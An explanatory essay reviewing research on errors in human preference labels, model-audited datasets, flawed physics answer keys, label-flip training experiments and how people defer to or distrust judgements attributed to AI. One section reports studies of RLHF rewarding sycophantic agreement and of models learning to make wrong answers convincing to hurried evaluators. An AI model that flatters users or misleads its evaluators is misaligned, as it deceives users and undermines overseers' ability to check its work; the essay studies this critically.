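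Converting comparisons into separate "good" and "bad" labels creates errors that the raters never made. Suppose a rater correctly picks the better of two good lasagne recipes. The conversion labels the other recipe "bad", but a classifier that sees it alone will correctly classify it as good.

The estimates for other datasets fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues found between 1.4% and 6.1% noise in three datasets that record scores for single replies, and 48% in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, records which of two texts people preferred. Those datasets differ in other ways too, and HH-RLHF surely contains some real mistakes, but it would be wrong to read 39% as the share of raters' choices that were mistaken.

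In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) found the 191 errors by searching for pairs that clash with similar ones. A language model estimated how likely the recorded choice was, then estimated it again after seeing a similar conversation and the choice recorded there. They repeated this with 15 neighbours for each pair and flagged the 450 test pairs with the most unusual shifts in the estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong.

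Gemini found the flagged pair itself at fault in only 31.5% of cases (about 142), so the 191 errors seem to include some of the neighbours. The team then repeated the comparisons with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

| Figure for HH-RLHF | What it counts | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
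| 39% | Single replies with a suspect label | Cleanlab |
| 18.4% | Randomly chosen test pairs with a faulty label | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 2.2% (191 of 8,552) | Errors found by checking 450 flagged pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 0.4% (38 of 8,552) | The same, under a stricter rule | All three models |

The random sample gives the closest estimate of the overall error rate, and 18.4% of the test set would be nearly 1,600 pairs. That figure depends on how strict one model was. If requiring all three models to agree reduced it by the same proportion as it reduced the 191, it would fall to about 4%. The last two rows are not error rates for the dataset, because the search covered only a small part of it.

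### When models audit people

The three models agreed with one another on only 48% of the pairs they judged, which makes them less reliable for correcting inconsistent human labels. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how strict each model is before it marks a label as wrong. They also warn that models may agree because they share the same biases, so a unanimous verdict from them is weaker evidence than one from independent judges.

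Other models mostly agreed with the arbitrators. When asked which reply was better, they disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the whole test set, but on 73–83% of the confirmed errors and 87–95% of the unanimous ones. This could be because the labels are wrong, but it could equally be because language models have similar preferences.

The team also trained a model on the dataset with the suspect labels left in. The model favoured the human choice in 71% of the clean pairs but in only 41% of the confirmed errors. This is good evidence that the suspect labels conflict with the rest of the data. However, annotators who sincerely held a minority view would produce the same result, because training pulls a model towards the majority's choices.

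A better check uses human labels that no model has changed. When the team trained a new model on the repaired data, it matched 68.96% of the original test labels, up from 68.45%. That gain, about 44 of 8,535 pairs with one training run for each version, suggests that at least some of the repairs were sound.

Scoring a model on labels that other models have corrected is riskier. Suppose a model disagrees with 37 labels in 100 and a developer overwrites all 37 with the model's choices. Its measured accuracy rises from 63% to 100%, although the model hasn't changed. The developer has also erased the evidence that people wanted something else in those 37 cases.

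### Error or difference of opinion

Whether an unusual label is wrong depends partly on what the rater was asked to do. Some of the training labels that Gemini rejected favoured a harmful instruction over a safe refusal. Raters who gave those labels broke the rules if the company had told them to prefer refusals, but if it had asked for their own opinion, some may have honestly thought the chatbot refused too much.

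Experts disagree as well, even when they take their time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

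Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Between researchers who had not talked to each other, it fell from 53% to 49%. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher claimed strong confidence after the discussion, which was less than a fifth of cases. The team built its benchmark from confident judgements in which the two scores also differed by at least two points out of five. It estimates agreement on the resulting 92 pairs at 77%. A more direct comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

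The 77% describes how well these researchers agree on cases chosen for being clear. It is a sensible target for a model on the same cases, where the best model scored 60%, but it would be a misleading estimate of how well experts agree about research proposals in general.

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the transcripts, and they attribute 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to ignorance of earlier work. More care could have prevented those. They attribute another 23% to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, which running the experiment might settle. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which checking would not resolve.

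Time may have mattered too, since the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion. That objection applies more strongly to Mara, who had fifteen seconds.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Physics problems offer a firmer test because someone can redo the calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Every corrected solution matched the model's answer.

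The model's disagreement was far more useful here than in HH-RLHF, because the specialists could check it and concede when they were wrong. Otherwise the first score would have stood, and an expert's mistake would have been counted as the model's.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six widely used sets of physics questions. In the three sets drawn from public sources, they examined 152 cases marked as model failures and found that four were real. The other 148 came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or faulty grading. One grading program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

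On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from specialists, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but the corrected test kept only 116 of the 202 questions. The model averaged about 96 right answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the higher percentage comes from the shorter list. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is more persuasive because the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. The score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

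On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This audit can't find wrong solutions that the model matched. The specialists in TheoPhysEval likewise revisited their solutions after the model had disagreed with them. Both audits show that answer keys contain errors, but neither gives an unbiased count of them, and their method favours the model.

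### Human labels made with chatbots

Some answers credited to humans are partly the work of AI. Chandra and colleagues disclose that some of their specialists used AI tools to solve the problems. Paid annotators have less reason to disclose this, since a client paying for human judgement may reject the work.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West's *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated from keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text that 33–46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model. The sample was small and the task involved writing, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to people who press one of two buttons. A button press provides even less evidence of whether a person or a model made the judgement.

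Chatbot use can make labels look better than they are. Suppose two annotators choose between two labels and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, so they agree on 68% of items. Now suppose each secretly hands a random half of the items to the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same item. Both annotators submit the chatbot's answer on a quarter of the items and always agree on those. This raises their overall agreement to 76%, while their accuracy stays at 80%.

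If a developer then tests that chatbot against these "human" labels, it will match every label it wrote itself, including the wrong ones.

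## Training experiments with flawed human labels

An audit can count suspect labels, but measuring their effect on a model takes an experiment in which researchers train the same kind of model on the same items and change only the labels. Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm to a model's accuracy. Mistakes that many people make in the same direction do more harm, because the model learns them as part of the pattern in the labels.

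### Describing a thing and judging it

Honest labels can still make a model less accurate if the labellers answered a different question from the one the model will be used to decide. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented rules. An item broke a rule if it had any one of three features.

| Rule | Features that break it | Extra violations when people only described the features |
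|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meal policy | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Pet code for an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive appearance | 15–20 points |
| Forum guidelines | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

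The team recruited 3,373 crowdworkers in the United States and Canada and collected labels for 2,000 photos or comments per rule. One group never saw the rule and only said whether each of three features was present. The team recorded a violation if a person ticked any of them. A separate group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the verdict. Each item received labels from 20 people in each group, which gave 40,000 verdicts per group for each rule.

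The group that only described features produced more violations than the other group under all four rules. If people applied rules mechanically, the two groups' verdicts would have been the same. The groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals and on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most. They differed on only 3.5% of the forum comments.

Some of the gap could be arithmetic, since one wrong tick out of three is enough for a violation. Someone who wrongly ticks each absent feature 5% of the time will turn about 14% of blameless items into violations. But this compounding can't explain why the describing group ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the judging group did. The gap also persisted when the team told another group of describers the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking for the verdict after the features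 instead of before them made no significant difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Wrongly calling a skirt a violation accuses its wearer, which is more harmful than wrongly describing the skirt as short. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

The team trained identical models on the two sets of labels, using an image classifier for the photos and a small language model for the comments. They tested both versions against the judging group's verdicts on items held back from training. Under all four rules, the models trained on descriptions were less accurate than those trained on verdicts and wrongly reported more violations. On average, accuracy fell as much as it did from randomly corrupting 20–40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50–95% of the data. For the comments, using verdicts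 as labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1%. These results varied a good deal between training runs.

A user of the finished model would be unlikely to notice the problem, because the model outputs "violation" or "no violation" whether the labellers were describing a skirt or judging its wearer. The usual accuracy test wouldn't help, because test labels from the same source would have the same extra severity. To find the problem, a user would need either the wording of the question the labellers answered, which Balagopalan and colleagues say developers seldom disclose, or new verdicts from people who had read the rule.

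The size of the gap depends on the items. The team picked photos and comments in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so a typical stream of school meals or forum posts would probably contain more clear cases and show a smaller gap. The extra violations also count as errors only if the aim is to reproduce what people decide when asked for a judgement. The paper leaves open whether it is better to establish the facts before reaching a verdict, but a company that promises human judgement at scale should deliver those judgements. Mara's instructions to mark threats of violence as harmful use the same shortcut. If someone had asked her whether the site should delete the tomato message, she might have said no.

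### Random flips and shared errors

Let P be the share of raters who prefer reply A to reply B. If an experimenter swaps a random share e of the recorded choices, the recorded share for A becomes

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(P − 0.5).

As long as the swap rate e is below one half, the majority choice stays the same and only its lead shrinks. Swapping 30% of the choices turns an 80:20 split into 62:38 and reduces the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still has the higher reward. When raters are almost evenly split, identifying the majority equally reliably takes about six times as many labels at this swap rate.

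Errors that raters share can do more harm than random ones. If 60% of raters prefer an accurate reply to a flattering one, swapping 20% of the choices at random leaves the accurate reply ahead, 56 to 44. If instead one rater in five always chooses flattery, whatever they would otherwise have preferred, only 12% of the choices change, but the accurate reply loses, 48 to 52. More labels from the same mix of raters wouldn't help, and a classifier trained on them can exaggerate the bias, as an image classifier did in Glickman and Sharot's study.

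In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped between 10% and 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF and tested models on the original labels. The two models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, by 4.5 points with 30%, and by 17.4 points, to chance, with 50%. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies shrank much sooner, halving at about 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

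Wu concludes that accuracy, the figure developers usually watch, does not reveal the damage. This is partly right, but an ideal learner would also show much of the shrinkage. With 25% swaps, the formula above halves the gap on a nearly even pair, a reduction that falls between Wu's two figures. A smaller gap can accurately reflect less certain data, and developers can compensate by lowering the penalty weight β.

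The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would also occur between two models trained on identical labels with different random starting points.

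To see how this would affect a chatbot, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the highest-scoring one from groups of increasing size. The reward model trained on unaltered labels then judged the picks. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%, because labels swapped half the time contain no information about preferences. Yet the reward model trained on 50% corrupted labels still gave its picks higher scores as the groups grew, since adding candidates can't lower the best score. A developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress from a reward model that had learned nothing about what people prefer and had partly ordered the replies by length.

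Training can help identify labels that were flipped at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates, during training, how likely each label is to be wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, the average estimate was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen untouched one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method works because a random flip conflicts with the labels on similar pairs, whereas an error that most raters share does not.

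Real mistakes probably fall between these extremes. People waver more over close calls than over obvious ones, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which proposes a way to correct flipped labels, lets the probability of a flip depend on the content of the two replies. Wu also compared swapping the 30% of pairs with the widest reward gaps and the 30% with the narrowest. Swapping the narrowest did more damage, changing the order of 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% for the widest. This result is odd, because reversing the clearest pairs should mislead a model more, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

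Fewer studies directly compare random and systematic errors. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained models to predict human ratings from the scores of several AI judges, after distorting some of the ratings. With random noise in 30% of the data, the models still explained over half of the variation in ratings. Systematic distortions did more harm, and the models explained less than 40% when half the data was affected. Because the amounts of distortion differ, these two figures don't show how much worse systematic distortion is. One of the distortions, rating everything up to two points too high or too low, would matter less if raters compared two replies, because a generous rater would be generous to both.

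Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain how a shared error could spread. If strained raters keep choosing replies with soothing phrases, a reward model may start to reward the phrases themselves. It would then do so even in conversations that no strained rater saw. They base this argument on how reward models learn and report no experiment of their own.

Errors can also enter after a person has chosen. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies each. In four of each person's comparisons, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked for their reasons. People pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases. In another 69, their reasons fitted the reply they had originally picked, so they hadn't simply adopted the new one. The experiment suggests that a company can't rely on raters to notice when its software records their choices wrongly,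 though it doesn't show that the original choices were bad.

Software sometimes garbles ratings. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose ratings came from a language model. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

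### Confident and agreeable answers

By 2024, researchers had identified several errors that raters seemed to share. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

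Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference becomes a reward for agreement. They compare answers that agree with a user's false statement to answers that correct it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing them over corrections are above zero. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer 55:45 in nine of ten comparisons and the correcting answer 95:5 in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so correction gets the higher average reward. If raters had also favoured agreement 55:45 in the tenth, agreement would have got the higher average reward, and mild training on that reward would have produced more of it.

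They then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger groups made agreement with the false belief more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

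This is good evidence that a biased reward can push a chatbot towards agreement, but weaker evidence that the raters caused the bias, because the experiment changed the prompts and not the labels. Some of the reward models may simply have been unable to distinguish true answers from false ones. On most of the prompts, the reward was higher for correction than for agreement.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Their evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the answers, but the answers were correct hardly more often. On reading questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

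Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. They report that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. The chatbot in training was given a passage cut so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur.

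They reran only one of the three original set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, about a third of the prompts also exceeded the length limit, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. In a reply printed with the LessWrong version, Wen's team said that cutting long texts is common practice and that busy human raters can't read a long reference text for every answer either.

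That reply is partly convincing as a description of hurried rating, but it narrows the claim. The reading experiment shows what can happen when the judge can't check the answer and the chatbot often can't find it, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes chatbots misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is the over-agreeable ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

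### Models that outdo their labellers

A model can be more reliable than the people who labelled its training data, because training on many similar items works like a majority vote. If people label 1,000 nearly identical messages, and each label independently has a 70% chance of being right, a classifier that can't tell the messages apart will give them all the majority label, which is almost certainly correct. It would still score only about 70% against the original labels.

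In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers let a model overrule human preferences, reversing 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. They then trained chatbots directly on the original and the altered choices. Both versions beat the starting model, but the one trained on altered labels won by more on both datasets. The researchers infer that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Some reversals may not have been corrections, though, since a model that imposes the majority's taste on everyone may also win more comparisons.

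Only people's judgement settles whether a skirt is too short for the office, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to do better than the labellers at applying rules like the dress code. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that their results undermine talk of "superhuman" performance on this kind of judgement.

Better human labels also help. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million. People carefully checked a small part, and models guided by those checks sorted the rest. When the paper appeared, the team's best 8-billion-parameter model outscored all other open reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. In an earlier trial, simply adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the team's starting model.

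The team reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, which raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. This is weak evidence about human raters, because most of the data came from the project's second stage, which used no pairs that people had originally labelled.

A smaller experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
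|---|---|
| No new checks (the starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The full procedure required annotators to look up factual claims and have a model run any code, but the annotators made the final decision. Each row used a different set of pairs, and the team found that the choice of pairs could shift scores by up to 0.6 points. That choice may therefore explain the entire 0.4-point gain from showing people only the conversation and two replies. The 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is much harder to attribute to the choice of pairs, but it reflects the combined work of people and their tools. Liu and colleagues also filtered the data with language models alone, without human-checked examples to guide them, and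 gained 0.1 points.

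## Experiments that change only the named source of a judgement

Researchers test whether naming a machine as the source of a judgement adds trust by attributing the same judgement at random to a person or a machine. The effect has varied across many such experiments. Greek teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less when they thought an AI had given it, but Danish doctors gave a test result less weight when they thought an AI had produced it.

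Algorithm appreciation, the title of a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore, is a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey about people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Later writers often use it for any reluctance to rely on an algorithm. The same person may show both tendencies, preferring an algorithm at first and abandoning it after seeing it make one mistake.

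The results also depend on whether the experimenters measure acceptance, perceived fairness or perceived bias. Acceptance is whether people act on a judgement or let it stand. Perceived fairness is whether they call the judgement fair, and perceived bias is whether they think an irrelevant trait such as race or sex influenced it. For example, the employee who hears Tom's appeal may consider the system unfair and still uphold its verdict, leaving Tom's message deleted.

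### A wrong mark under two names

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether working professionals would accept a wrong mark. They showed each of 1,339 teachers across Greece a pupil's exercise that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. About half saw an exercise with four of five answers right, which deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh. The rest saw one with a single right answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was lenient. A computer randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and the teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

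A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The team measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, in either direction. If the fair mark was 8, a teacher who kept a harsh mark of 5 was 3 points off, and one who raised it to 8 was 0 points off.

For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.39 points under the colleague's name and 1.59 under the AI's, a difference of 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics raised the difference from 0.20 to 0.30 points, the 22% that the paper reports. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference is about 0.1 to 0.5 points. Each teacher saw one of the two names at random, so the unadjusted 14% is also a reasonable estimate.

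If every teacher had either left the mark at 5 or raised it to 8, these averages would mean that 46% left it at 5 when told it came from a colleague, and 53% when told it came from an AI. Naming the AI increased the uncorrected error, but most of that error would have remained under the colleague's name too, because many teachers were reluctant to overrule anyone.

For lenient marks, the average gap was 1.94 under the colleague's name and 1.82 under the AI's, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41 points, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the AI's name may still have affected lenient marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases when they analyse them together. But if we treat the two separate estimates as independent, chance alone would produce a difference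 that large about one time in seven.

The 22% measures distance from the fair mark, so a larger figure means that teachers corrected less. Some press coverage reverses the main result. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, writes that experts who thought they were checking a machine became "more interventionist" and compensated for its harshness. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, from the university of one of the researchers, reports the direction correctly.

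In that article, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the three researchers, suggests that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own mark, and a teacher who has just overruled a mark has a reason to think poorly of whoever gave it. The paper attributes about 73% of the harsh-mark effect to perceived ability, but it also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh. Both can be true only if teachers who thought more highly of the grader corrected its mark more, which is the opposite of deferring to a machine because it seems competent.

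The teachers left the AI's harsh marks standing more often than a colleague's, even though they were, on average, somewhat unwilling to let an AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5) and rated the ethics of it at −1.3. The team asked these questions after the experiment, so the answers may partly reflect what the teachers had just seen. Still, someone who surveyed these teachers about AI would probably not have predicted how they treated its marks.

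The effect looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because some of these differences could be due to chance. The study is also limited because each teacher marked one invented exercise, with the right answers pointed out and no real pupil affected. In ordinary marking, fatigue and ambiguity might make teachers rely more on an AI or more on their own judgement.

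### Human answers under a machine's name

One of Glickman and Sharot's experiments is closer to what happened to Mara's labels, because some participants saw other people's answers presented as a machine's.

First, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. "More sad" was correct for exactly half of the groups, but people chose it 53% of the time. The team trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65% of 300 new groups "more sad", because favouring the more common answer is a good way to match inconsistent labels. The same classifier trained on the correct answers had a bias of only one percentage point. Another 50 people, who studied the first 50 people's answers before judging new faces, chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not clearly more than 53%.

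The team then recruited 200 new people and split them into four equal groups. For each set of faces, participants gave an answer, saw another answer, and could then switch. Two groups saw the classifier's answers, and two saw answers from the people who had studied the first group's answers. Within each pair, the team told one group that the answers came from an AI and the other that they came from another participant.

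| True source | Named source | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Classifier | Another participant | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another participant | 11.3% | 0.9 points (no clear change) |

The people's answers are the closest match to Mara's case. Participants who disagreed with these answers switched nearly three times as often when they thought an AI had produced them. When answers were presented as an AI's, participants switched about as often whether people (31.8%) or the classifier (32.7%) had actually produced them. In a separate experiment, participants who saw no other answer changed their minds about 4% of the time.

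The last column measures a slower effect. It compares the answers participants gave for each face before seeing the source's answer with those they had given in an earlier round on their own. A drift towards "more sad" would mean that participants had picked up the source's bias and were not just copying its answers. The true source mattered more here, presumably because the classifier's bias was stronger. The named source also contributed, though less clearly. Its effect grew during the session but was not significant when averaged over the whole session. Among participants who saw people's answers under the AI's name, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.0% in the first block of trials to 54.6% in the last.

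The two descriptions differed in more than the named source. The team told participants that the AI had been trained to perform the task, but described the person only as another participant who had already done it. A preference for trained judges over random strangers could produce the same results without any special respect for machines. A future experiment could separate these explanations by describing the person as trained too.

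The extra switching may also have reduced accuracy only slightly. The first group's answers were right 63% of the time and the classifier's 66%. If a participant and a source are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, each is right in half of their disagreements, so switching doesn't change the participant's accuracy on average. The drift towards "more sad" is better evidence of harm, because it also appeared in judgements participants made before seeing the other answer. The effect was modest, though, and was measured in groups of 50 online participants doing an unfamiliar task with little at stake.

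Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that people are poor judges of how much a machine influences them. Participants worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one to estimate what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had equal measured influence. The accurate algorithm also improved their own estimates, so learning from a machine isn't a fault in itself.

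### When a machine's name carries less weight

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) found that doctors distrusted AI even when it was as accurate as a familiar test. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw a further piece of evidence and then diagnosed again. Some saw an AI prediction, and others saw a result from a dipstick, a test strip they commonly use. The researchers gave both the same accuracy.

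The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to a dipstick result. For instance, if a dipstick result raised a doctor's estimate from 40% to 60%, a 41% smaller revision would raise it only to about 52%. Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI.

This is good evidence of scepticism towards AI, but the alternative was a test strip, not a person, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have given more weight to an equally accurate opinion from a colleague. The physicians also made other mistakes despite their distrust. When they saw the AI's prediction together with another signal that added no information, they tended to treat the two as separate evidence, much like the reviewer who counts one flag twice. In the team's experiment, the physicians prescribed more antibiotics when they had the AI signal.

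In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists made a similar pair of mistakes, giving AI predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own reading of the case. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people also responded too little to AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. But they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

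People may give a machine too little weight and still trust it more than they would trust another person. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, participants kept their own answer in about two-thirds of their disagreements with the classifier when they knew it was an AI, compared with almost nine-tenths of their disagreements with people they knew were human.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had no such comparison group. They asked 373 people to judge whether statements about events such as car accidents were truthful, with the help of a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. People followed the accurate version more, but they departed more from verdicts given with higher confidence, especially verdicts that someone was lying. Their adjustments either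 worsened the detector's performance or had no effect.

Loconte and colleagues found that this was partly because participants overestimated their own ability to detect lies. They also point out that people usually assume others are honest and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. The last two explanations are not specific to machines, so participants may have been rejecting the accusations rather than the AI.

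Nahar, Tripto and colleagues made that comparison in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) and found that people were more easily misled by comments attributed to a human. The researchers showed 505 people in the United States 32 comments on news articles, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One of these defended a fear of snakes by saying that Nepalese people had always had it. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw one of four descriptions of the author, or none, and rated the comments' logic from 1 to 5.

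| Stated author | Average logic rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None given | 2.40 |

Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the description. The ratings without a description were close to those under the AI's name, so the human's name seems to have raised trust, while the AI's name did little to lower it. Participants also took about 25 minutes instead of 28 when a person was named as the author or lead author, which Nahar and colleagues read as a sign of less careful thought.

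Almost a whole point on a five-point scale is a surprisingly large effect for a short description. Naming a human author also raised the ratings far above those for no author, which is odd because readers of news comments would presumably assume that a person wrote them. The result is worth replicating. Participants here were judging an argument, not deciding whether to overrule a verdict. Someone who dislikes AI-written opinions may still accept an AI's count of a pupil's right answers.

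### What people call fair

The results of *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) give little support for the claim in its abstract that people see a decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it. In the study, 642 UK residents read about a police officer who used either personal experience or an algorithm to decide whether to stop and search someone, or whether to send extra police to a crime hotspot. Across both situations, the difference in perceived fairness was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.242).

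The average combines opposite effects in the two situations. Participants thought the algorithm-based decision slightly fairer for the stop and search, but less fair for the hotspot. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial disparities in stop and search and may therefore be more open to a machine. This is plausible, but they made no prediction about the two situations before the experiment.

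Participants did report less trust in the algorithm, where trust meant confidence that the officer had acted effectively and appropriately. The difference came entirely from the hotspot case, where the officer's own judgement scored 0.19 and the algorithm −0.41, on a scale where individuals typically differed by about 0.8. The scores for the stop and search were almost identical, at 0.12 and 0.10. An officer took the action in every version of the story, so the experiment compares an officer acting alone with an officer using software and provides little evidence of what people would think of a machine acting by itself.

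The outcome affected trust more than the method did. Averaged over both situations, trust was 0.46 higher when the police action succeeded than when it failed, and 0.31 higher when the officer relied on experience than on the algorithm. People who had read about a successful use of the algorithm also supported police algorithms in general more than those who had read about an unsuccessful one. Some of that extra support may be undeserved, because one stop and search that turns up stolen tools is weak evidence of an algorithm's overall error rate.

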